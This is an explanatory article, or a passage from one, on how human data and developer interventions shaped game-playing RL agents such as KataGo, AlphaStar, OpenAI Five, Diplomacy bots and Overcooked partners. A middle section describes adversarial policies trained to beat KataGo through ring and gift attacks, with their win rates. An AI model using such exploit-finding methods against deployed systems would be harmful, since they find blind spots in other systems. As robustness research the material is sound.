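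The search formula shows why such a move can stay hidden. Suppose c is 1 and the network gives its top move a probability of 0.5. Even if all 1,600 simulations have gone to the top move, its bonus is 0.5 × 40 / 1,601, or 0.0125, while the neglected move's bonus is 0.00008 × 40, or 0.0032. The search won't try the neglected move even once unless its estimated value is higher than the top move's. The network then trains on a search that ignored the move, which lowers its probability further. Both AlphaGo Zero and KataGo add random noise to the probabilities to counteract this, but according to the KataGo documentation, noise alone doesn't prevent it.

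One blind spot was Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a very complicated joseki. KataGo's developers first added an option that made the program avoid the sequence. They then changed its training so that, according to the release note *Experimental Neural Nets*, between 5 and 10 percent of self-play games began from positions in human games or other outside sources. Some positions came with a "hint", a possible good move that the search had to examine more deeply. KataGo still played both sides and learned from the results, so people chose some of the positions it practised without telling it which moves were right.

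The new networks handled the flying dagger significantly better but weren't necessarily stronger overall. In KataGo's records, the 40-block network was rated 1,687 on day 117 and 1,690 on day 145, after four weeks of experiments with outside data. Its rating then rose to 1,919 by day 157, but the developers attribute the large gains to a lower learning rate. (These ratings use a different baseline from AlphaGo's.)

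The ratings probably understate the benefit, because they come mainly from games between KataGo networks, which rarely reach the positions people added. KataGo's developers write in its introductory notes that outside data isn't necessary for top-level play, but that it helps a little against some opponents and noticeably when people use the program to analyse human games.

A later network, trained by self-play without KataGo's hand-made positions, provides some further evidence. The professional Ryan Li played the flying dagger against it, and *Adversarial policies in Go* comments that the old weakness seemed to have returned. This was only one game, and the network also had a different design.

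When the aim is narrow, most training games can also start from outside positions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how KataGo's developers studied a famous Go problem, Igo Hatsuyoron 120, by starting about 70 percent of self-play games from positions within it. Many of these positions came from earlier human attempts to solve the problem. The other 30 percent were ordinary games, which kept the program from losing its general skill.

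### The weakness against encircled groups

Researchers found a more serious blind spot in 2022. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned to make KataGo form a closed ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The attacker won more than half its games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, although amateurs could beat the attacker.

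In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggested that KataGo had probably learned a simple way of judging whether a group is safe, which works in more than 99.9 percent of cases but fails for rings. Self-play produced too few rings to correct it. Wu was more than 70 percent confident in this explanation. Notable cases of rings come up only every few years in top professional play, so training on human game records might not have helped much either. Correcting the mistake required someone to know about it and choose the right positions.

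From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) reports that retrained attackers could still beat them.

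| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the added positions | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

These percentages show that attacks needing little computing still worked after the positions were added. The gift attack, for example, took only 6 percent as much computing as KataGo's own training. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. More search fixes this mistake more easily than KataGo's mistakes with the rings. Because the attackers and the amount of search differ, the percentages can't be compared to tell whether KataGo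 was becoming more or less secure.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack. The May 2024 network still lost most of its games to an attacker that used a larger ring. A person who understands one ring attack can easily defend against the others, but KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea behind them.

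Tseng and colleagues also tried replacing hand-picked positions with an automatic process. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against an attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final network was harder to beat, but a new attacker still won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move. That attacker won 4 percent when KataGo used 4,096 simulations, but a different attacker won 42 percent even when KataGo used 65,536.

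They also trained a vision transformer, a different type of network, by self-play. It lost 78 percent of its games against a retrained ring attack, so the older network design can't be the only cause. The researchers suspect that self-play itself is a cause, because an agent that meets only opponents that play the way it does has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

KataGo was still training in May 2026, according to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). Its current networks have therefore trained for about two years longer than the newest one in these tests and may resist the same attackers better.

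### Why Go could do without human examples

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it did have some human knowledge of Go. Its search relied on the game's exact rules to calculate the result of any move without trying it on a real opponent, and its designers also built in the symmetry of the board.

Every game also has a clear winner. The researchers used a scoring system that works on any final position and capped games at 722 moves, so even two random players produced a result to learn from, which a random player of Montezuma's Revenge might not.

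Simulation produces games quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move. Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned from 100,000 human games, according to Quanta Magazine (2017), so self-play supplied about 49 times as many.

Finally, the two players have opposed interests. If the agent makes a mistake that its copy can exploit, the copy wins and the agent learns from the loss. It doesn't have to guess a partner's conventions. Self-play fails to correct a mistake only when the copy has the same blind spot, as with the rings.

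These features don't guarantee success. RLGame had them too, but it lacked AlphaGo Zero's search and millions of games, and its agents still wandered after thousands of games of self-play. The result was the opposite in StarCraft II, a much larger game in which players can't see the whole map: human replays proved valuable.

Hidden information makes this kind of search much harder. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) tested two search programs against a rule-based expert at the card game Gin Rummy. The program that could see the opponent's cards won 85 percent of games with 120 simulations per move, while the one that had to guess them never won more than 26 percent. Programs using other methods have still beaten professional players at poker, which also has hidden cards.

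Self-play also can't teach an agent to play like a person. In July 2024, KataGo's developers released a network trained on human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks and periods. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists it separately from the main training run. People can combine it with KataGo's search for strong play in a more human style.

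## Human replays and developers' changes to training: StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games in which players, unlike in Go, see only part of the map and act several times a second. In 2019, two programs reached a very high level in these games with different kinds of human help. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II partly from replays (recordings of human games). OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 almost entirely through self-play, but its developers wrote detailed rewards for it and kept changing its training.

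### Why random play rarely finds a strategy

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains units and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but the agent would first have to construct the right buildings, produce aircraft and learn to control them. Until it can do all of this, it will lose more often than with ground units, so training discourages the first steps towards using aircraft.

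An agent is unlikely to find even the opening of such a plan by chance, but human replays contain whole plans that already work. If a strategy needs 20 buildings and units in order, and the agent picks each one correctly one time in ten, it will complete the sequence about once in 10²⁰ games.

### Three ways to use a replay

AlphaStar first used replays to learn a starting policy. The researchers trained a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 replays from the top 22 percent of players, then trained it further on 16,000 replays of wins by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, this imitation policy ranked above 84 percent of human players on the game's official server.

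The second use was to reduce the agent's reward throughout reinforcement learning whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the policy trained to imitate humans. This penalty discouraged the agent from abandoning a human strategy just because it couldn't yet win with it.

The third use was to give the agent a human plan to follow. From a replay, the program listed the first 20 buildings and units the player had made, in order, and everything the player had at any point in the game. The agent received these lists as input and sometimes earned extra reward for matching them.

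For the build order, this reward depended on the edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. If the person made a worker, a barracks, a factory and a starport, and the agent made a worker, two barracks and a starport, the distance is 1. For the other list, the program counted the entries that differed. Each type of reward was active only a quarter of the time. The agent also trained without a plan, and it had no plan when it played against people.

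An agent that was winning with ground units therefore still had to practise with aircraft whenever the sampled player had built them. This kept the agent using several strategies long enough to become competent at them.

Replays also shaped AlphaStar's opponents. It trained in a league that included "exploiters", agents that looked for weaknesses in the others. According to DeepMind (2019), the league started with only agents trained to imitate human replays, and the program periodically reset exploiters to the imitation policy so that they would look for new weaknesses. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of players with each of the game's three races.

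### What each use added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of human data by training simpler versions of AlphaStar. The ratings below are on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0, and they can't be compared with the Go ratings.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
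| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human build orders | 1,540 |

The game's own "Very Easy" opponent scored 418, so the agent without human data was worse than a program meant for beginners.

Reinforcement learning added 84 rating points to imitation when the agent only started from human play, and 464 when the penalty was also applied. A good starting policy was apparently not enough, because the agent could lose useful human strategies before it learned to improve them. Using build orders added another 140 points. For comparison, adding exploiters to the league raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

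The researchers added the three uses in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show what the penalty or the build orders would achieve alone. They also report a single rating for each version and don't indicate how much it would vary across repeated runs.

A bigger limitation is that the runs stopped at ten billion steps, which is a little over two days at AlphaStar's usual training speed of about 50,000 steps a second. With more training, a StarCraft agent without human data might have caught up, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, although it had a much larger gap to close.

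The tests also used one map, one race and no exploiters. Agents were rated against opponents that had all been trained with human data, and some followed hand-picked human strategies. The ratings therefore measure success against fairly human-like play, which suits a program that will face people but might undervalue an agent with an unfamiliar style.

### Rewards written by hand

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy the main building in each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned to play, using five copies of one network, one per hero. In a game of about 45 minutes, it made about 20,000 decisions per hero. It played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older versions.

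Human game records had only one small role. During training, the script that bought each hero's items sometimes added one that people often buy for that hero, to make the games more varied.

With so many decisions per game, a win or loss says little about any one of them. At the start of the project, the developers therefore used their own knowledge of Dota 2 to write a list of rewards, including these:

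| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so they collect more of these rewards near the end. To stop the late game from dominating training, the program multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Destroying a barracks after 30 minutes was therefore worth 1.3 instead of 6. The program also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so that rewards earned by one team counted equally against the other.

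The design was loosely based on the potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell, but their guarantee doesn't apply to it. An agent could therefore do well on the list without improving its chance of winning. There is some evidence that reward from the list didn't always track the chance of winning. While debugging, a developer set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero, and the altered agent beat the original in about 55 percent of games. Its reward from the list was about the same, which the researchers think is why training hadn't produced the improvement.

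They also ran a small test with reward only for winning or losing. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed much more practice than an agent trained with the full list of rewards. It reached a rating of 155. On the same scale, random play scores 0, the hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger player wins about 80 percent of games. The agent could learn basic competence without the list, but the test was too small to show whether it could reach champion level that way.

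### From selfish heroes to a team

Most events on the list reward one hero, even if a teammate made them possible. The developers controlled how much the heroes shared with a setting called team spirit, w:

hero's reward = (1 − w) × own reward + w × team's average reward

Suppose one hero earns 5 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 1. If w is 0, the rewards stay at 5 and 0. If w is 0.3, the first hero gets 3.8 and each teammate gets 0.3. If w is 1, all five get 1.

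Sharing rewards encourages teamwork but makes it harder for a hero to learn which of its actions were good, because its reward also depends on what four others did. The developers therefore started with w at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. In short tests, heroes with no sharing learned fastest at first, but those with w at 0.5 soon did better. The researchers expected full sharing to work best late in training but didn't test this.

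### Teaching the team to attack Roshan

Roshan is a powerful neutral creature that stays in one place on the map. A team that kills him gets an item called the Aegis. Early in training, OpenAI Five's heroes were too weak to kill him and died when they tried, so they learned to stay away. By the time they were strong enough, they no longer went near him and so couldn't discover that an attack would now succeed. A random move by one hero wouldn't help, because killing Roshan takes a sustained attack.

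To solve this, the developers gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, anywhere from zero to the full amount. Suppose a weak team can do damage equal to a tenth of his full health before its heroes die. It always fails against Roshan at full health, but if his health is equally likely to be any value in that range, the same attack succeeds one time in ten, and every hero gets the reward for the Aegis.

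The network received Roshan's maximum health as an input, so it could learn to attack him when he was weak and avoid him when he was strong. As the heroes improved, they could kill stronger versions of him, and each success made them more likely to try a slightly harder one, up to the normal Roshan of a real match.

Like Salimans and Chen's method for Montezuma's Revenge, this change let the agent practise an easier version of the task first. However, people didn't demonstrate the attack; they only changed the game so that the agent could find it. The attack was already worthwhile because the agent received a reward of 5 for the Aegis.

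Berner and colleagues don't report a comparison run with Roshan at full health throughout, so it is unclear how much the change helped. They intervened in a similar way when the heroes developed a habit of moving as a group of five, which won fights but gave up resources elsewhere. The developers assigned each hero to certain paths across the map and penalised it for leaving them. When they later trained agents without this rule, they found that it had helped only a little, less than they had thought.

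### Operating on a network in mid-training

Over ten months, the developers also changed the network more than twenty times, in a process they called surgery. Some changes gave the agent new information or actions, and others adapted it to new versions of Dota 2. The developers began training on one new version only eight days before the match against the world champions, which left no time to train a new agent.

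The main difficulty was adding to the network without damaging what it had already learned. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 0.5, giving 1.5. If the developers add a second input of 7 with a random weight of 0.4, the output jumps to 4.3 and disrupts the calculations that depend on it. If the new weight is 0, the output stays at 1.5, and training can then raise the weight if the new input proves useful.

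The developers of OpenAI Five had to introduce new actions gradually. Dota 2 players can pay to bring a dead hero back at once, an action called buyback. A script originally made this decision for the agent. When the developers gave the network control of buyback in every game at once, it used buyback badly, and the agent started adapting its whole strategy to games in which every player did the same. To avoid such setbacks, the developers introduced changes in a few training games at first and slowly increased the share to 100 percent. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and increased the share more slowly.

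In the last days before a tournament in August 2018, OpenAI Five's developers tried a series of learning rates, hoping for a sudden improvement. The system lost both its games there. The developers concluded that human intuition, especially under time pressure, is a poor way to choose such settings.

### The run that started again

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 public games, including 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. The developers next trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game, network and rewards. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, and it won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

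OpenAI Five stopped improving at a lower skill level than Rerun, so its long history of changes may have limited it. But it had also spent months with experimental settings that Rerun never used, and there was only one run of each kind. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of surgery from those of the settings.

Rerun also depended on the first run, in which the developers had spent ten months finding out which information, settings and training conditions worked. Rerun used these results from the start. The developers estimate that the project would have taken 40 months if they had started again after each major change. Rerun's success is a good reason to retrain once the design is finished, but it doesn't show that they could have skipped the earlier work.

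Changing the game gradually seems to have helped in one case. When the developers tried to train Rerun with every item available from the start, an item called Divine Rapier caused the agents' performance to decline. OpenAI Five had received the same item late in training without trouble. The researchers suspect this was because its heroes were sharing all their rewards by then.

### Did OpenAI Five learn without people?

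One answer is yes, because OpenAI Five never imitated human moves and so was not limited by the quality of human play. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) had already described this advantage of self-play for an earlier program. The test with reward only for winning also suggests that self-play could produce basic skill without the hand-written list.

OpenAI Five's developers taught it a great deal. They decided which kinds of progress to reward, wrote scripts for buying items and choosing which abilities to improve, watched for bad habits and changed the game to correct them. Berner and colleagues think the rewards probably influenced the agent's style. Early versions favoured large group fights over gathering resources. The final agent played more like people do, but moved its heroes around the map more often.

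The second answer is more accurate about how much human knowledge went into the agent. OpenAI Five learned without human examples but had constant human guidance. AlphaStar relied on human examples, and its main reward was the result of the game. People had to steer both agents toward the parts of a huge game that were worth exploring.

### Strategy games since 2025

*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, the developer's own account, describes two generations of an agent for Generals.io, an online game in which players spread armies across a mostly hidden grid and try to capture the opponent's base. Comparing the two agents shows how much of the human help later work could remove.

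The first, from 2025, began by imitating human games. Many of the 347,000 available replays were games in which neither side tried to win, and a network trained on them learned to do nothing. The developer removed these and kept only games with strong players, which left 16,320. Imitating them produced an agent at about the level of the top 150 players.

Self-play took the agent into the top 100, but it settled on an extremely aggressive style that good defenders could beat. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) reports that bonuses for having more land, soldiers and castles than the opponent corrected this, and the new agent won 71.9 percent of games against the one trained by self-play alone. The bonuses were potential-based, so in theory they left the best policies unchanged. Changing their weights still produced visibly different players, including one that expanded faster and another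 that hoarded soldiers, because the theory covers only the best possible policies and no agent in these runs had trained long enough to reach one.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained the second agent without human games, bonuses or older opponents. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The agent ranked first on the public ladder in ten consecutive weekly standings and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

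The agent still needed researchers to adjust the distance between the two bases during training. On a full-sized map, an untrained agent almost never finds the enemy base by chance, so it has no wins to learn from. The researchers placed the bases 2 to 6 squares apart at first and moved them further apart in stages, each time the agent could win 60 percent of its games against random play. As with Roshan, training began with an easier version of the task and later returned to the normal difficulty.

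The second agent also had a different network and a much faster simulator, which could run more than 40 million turns a second, so its success doesn't prove that human games had held back the first. It also doesn't show that AlphaStar could have done without replays, because a Generals.io player has at most 4,761 options per turn, far fewer than a StarCraft II player has.

Self-play has also succeeded in Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained the program Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars (*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, 2025). According to *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the program beat the four-time world champion with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

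*Pluto* is a self-play program for StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor to StarCraft II. One network plays all three races without scripts. In October 2026, a hobbyist known as ToraxXx presented a self-play agent for Warcraft III that had trained on a single desktop computer. Voss (2026), in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop*, reports that the agent won 90 percent of games against the game's hardest built-in opponent, which sees the whole map and collects double income. During training, the program adjusted the built-in opponent's income to keep the agent winning about half its games. Beating a built-in opponent is a much easier test than beating strong human players. AlphaStar's imitation policy already beat StarCraft II's "Elite" opponent in 96 percent of games with one race.

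Programs are also starting to take over the developer's role. In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), research agents based on language models developed a program that rivals top players of the strategy game Hearthstone Battlegrounds.

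## Staying close to human play in games with partners: Diplomacy and Overcooked

Most of the self-play successes described so far came from games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Odd play by an opponent usually helps the agent in these games, but when the agent depends on a partner, odd play by that partner can ruin its plan.

### Why agents that play well together can fail with people

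Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the difference between competition and cooperation with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch that earns it 3 points against the person's best reply, and it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch that earns both players 8 points if the person plays well, but if the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

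Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) use a game with two green squares, one at the top of the board and one at the bottom. A red and a blue player score only when they stand on different green squares. Red can go up and blue down, or the other way round. Either convention works perfectly if both players follow it, but if red follows the first and blue the second, they both go up and score nothing.

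In cooperative games, self-play settles on one convention more or less by accident and stays there, because a player that switches alone loses the reward. Self-play in competitive games keeps producing new situations, because opponents can exploit a fixed habit.

The conventions can be strange. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. No person would immediately understand this convention, and more self-play wouldn't correct it, because it already worked between the agents.

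### Diplomacy without human games

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. In the no-press version, the players can't talk. Each turn, they all write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. Two players who want to attack a third must therefore agree, without talking, on the target and on who attacks and who supports.

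If nobody wins, each player's score is their number of centres squared, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. For example, if three survivors have 16, 10 and 8 centres, the squares are 256, 100 and 64, which add up to 420, so the players score 61, 24 and 15 percent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 percent each.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, by self-play, without human games or hand-written bonuses. They first tested it on a two-player version, France against Austria, in which neither player has anyone to cooperate with. Top players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the 26 games that counted. DORA still averaged 87 percent, or 78 percent after a correction for luck.

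In seven-player Diplomacy, the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. DipNet only imitates people, while SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. A third agent also started from human-trained networks. It improved its value estimates through self-play but kept using the human-trained policy to suggest moves during training.

| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's score |
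|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DipNet | SearchBot | 0.8% |

The same program, DORA, apparently learned incompatible ways to cooperate in two separate runs. The player from each run scored far below 14.3 percent among copies of the other. If the two had differed only in strength, the stronger one should have scored above 14.3 percent.

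DORA beat the pure imitators and scored below average only among human-like agents that also searched. Imitation alone was weak, as DipNet's score of 0.8 percent among SearchBots shows.

### Weighing reward against human habits

Starting from human play helps, but an agent can drift away from it during self-play. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play mainly kept useful strategies available. In Diplomacy, the same kind of penalty can keep an agent's moves compatible with those of human players.

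As before, π is the agent's policy, τ the human reference policy and λ the weight of the penalty. If Q(a) is the value of action a, the agent chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln [ π(a) / τ(a) ]

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total. Adding a little probability to action a changes the total at the rate Q(a) − λ ln [ π(a) / τ(a) ] − λ, so this rate must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

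π(a) = τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each move's probability is therefore its human probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its value.

Suppose people play one move 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. The first move is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. With λ at 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27, so the agent plays the second move 23 percent of the time. With λ at 0.2, the second move's weight rises to 0.1 × 148.4 = 14.8, and the agent plays it 94 percent of the time. The moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.46. If people never played the second move, the agent would never play it either, however valuable it was.

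When two moves are equally valuable, the exponential factors cancel and the agent plays them in the same proportions as humans do, however small λ is. This is useful for conventions, because different conventions often earn the same reward.

The values also have to reflect how partners actually play. A support order has no effect if the other player doesn't make the matching attack, so an agent that expects its human partners to play like DORA will misjudge its own moves.

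### Diplodocus in a tournament with people

Diplodocus, a 2022 agent from Meta AI, uses self-play much as DORA does but applies this rule to all seven players. On each turn, it considers up to 30 likely moves for each player and looks one turn ahead. It draws each simulated player's λ from a range, because some people follow common habits more closely than others.

In the tournament, after the first turn, Diplodocus modelled the players with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 but chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001. Suppose the rarer move in the example is worth only 0.01 more than the common one. With λ at 0.1, its probability rises from 10 to 11 percent, while with λ at 0.0001 the agent is practically certain to play it. Diplodocus therefore expected fairly human play from others, while its own play was close to the best reply.

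*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* first compares agents in a mixed population of programs, most of them based on human data. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 percent. An agent that started from imitation but trained without the penalty scored 15 percent, DORA scored 13 percent, and an imitation agent scored 6 percent. The imitation agent used an older network, which may partly explain its low score.

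The researchers then organised 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. The table ranks players by a rating that adjusts for their opponents and starting countries.

| Player | Games | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
| Highest-rated person | 13 | 25% | 2 |
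| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

High and Low refer to the smallest λ used in training, which was 0.01 for High and 0.0001 for Low. BRBot learned the best reply to players that only imitate people.

The agents' scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so Diplodocus's lead over DORA is convincing, but its leads over BRBot and the best people are not. Since BRBot also learned from human games, the tournament is stronger evidence for using human data than for Diplodocus's particular way of using it. DORA, which trained by self-play alone, still scored close to average in games with people.

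Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak. The experts criticised DORA for starting conflicts with too many neighbours and misjudging how people would respond.

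### An imitated partner in Overcooked

Diplomacy players have rivals as well as allies, but in the cooking video game Overcooked, both players want the same thing. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained one imitator on half of the recordings to be the agent's training partner, and another on the rest to stand in for a person in tests. The agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, so human data affected only its partner's behaviour, not its reward or its own starting policy.

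Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one of three types of agent. Agents trained with a partner that imitated human play scored significantly higher overall than those trained by self-play or in a population of agents. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one. They sometimes waited for the person to serve soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept walking in one direction and bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with an imitator used both pots and tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

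The benefit was smaller with real people than with the imitator used for testing. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the imitator couldn't do.

The researchers also considered another explanation for the benefit. The imitator played more erratically than a self-play partner, so it may have helped by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training one self-play agent in many kitchens to see if that would also help.

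### Varied partners instead of human recordings

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the same benefit from artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 self-play agents from different random starting points. It saves three copies of each agent (untrained, half-trained and fully trained), which gives 96 partners. A new agent then learns to play with all of them, and it has to adapt to them because they no longer learn.

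The different starting points produce different conventions, and the saved versions provide different levels of skill. When tested with an imitator of people, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game if the agent's training had included less skilled partners, but only 4.7 if it had trained with fully trained partners alone.

In a study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other type, including agents trained with an imitation of a human player. People also preferred it to each of the others, although the preference over the agent trained with a human imitation was only just statistically significant.

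This shows that an agent can become a good partner without training on human recordings, at least in these kitchens, but not that such recordings are useless. The competing agent had trained with a single imitator, based on half of five recorded games per kitchen, while the new agent had 96 partners. A varied group of imitators would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers also chose the number of partners by testing agents with an imitator, so human data had a small role in the design.

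Varied self-play partners still share the game's reward, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

### New kitchens and new partners since 2025

Jha and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained an agent by self-play, with no human data and no population of partners, in kitchens from a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ layouts. People scored higher with this agent than with agents trained in populations, and they rated it above all the other agents in the study. Training in many kitchens can therefore replace some of the variety that other methods get from partners.

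It doesn't remove conventions altogether. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that some agents trained this way preferred to go clockwise round the ring-shaped kitchen and others anticlockwise. They also tested a simpler game in which two players had to meet at the same goal. With new partners in new layouts, agents trained only on varied layouts scored about half as much as agents trained on both varied layouts and varied partners.

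Their method combines both kinds of variety, and the agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which depends partly on its partner. Seventy-three people each played one game with each of six types of agent, in one of two kitchens. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the others had trained specifically for them. It still earned the highest average score. People rated it more adaptive and less frustrating than the others, and said it got in their way less.

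The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained, leaving the partner to finish filling it. With a less skilled partner, it went to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. But none of the six agents had trained on human recordings, so the study can't show whether adding them would have helped.

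Another approach is to search for partners that expose the agent's weaknesses. The difficulty is that the most damaging partner is one that sabotages the game. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, avoid this by choosing partners according to

regret = partner's score with its own copy − partner's score with the agent

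A partner that scores 10 with a copy of itself and 4 with the agent has a regret of 6, so it is worth practising with, whereas a saboteur that scores 0 with both has a regret of 0. The partners come from a network that was trained on simulated cooperative play and that the search can't alter. In tests with real people, this agent scored higher than agents from five earlier methods.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports good results from training with a range of imperfect partners. Forty people played one-minute games in five kitchens and rated its agent highest.

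You can't tell from a team's score how the players divided the work. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people working with an AI partner tended to deliver the soup themselves and leave the onions to the AI, but this made no observable difference to the score. Pairs of people improved over several games as they worked out shared strategies.

### Unfamiliar situations or unfamiliar conventions

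Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, argue that Overcooked is a poor test of whether agents can coordinate with strangers. They expanded an agent's self-play training to include situations that an unknown partner might create, and found that a lack of such situations explained most of the failures. This supports the alternative explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. It also suggests that unskilled partners and varied kitchens help because they take an agent into situations that expert self-play would miss.

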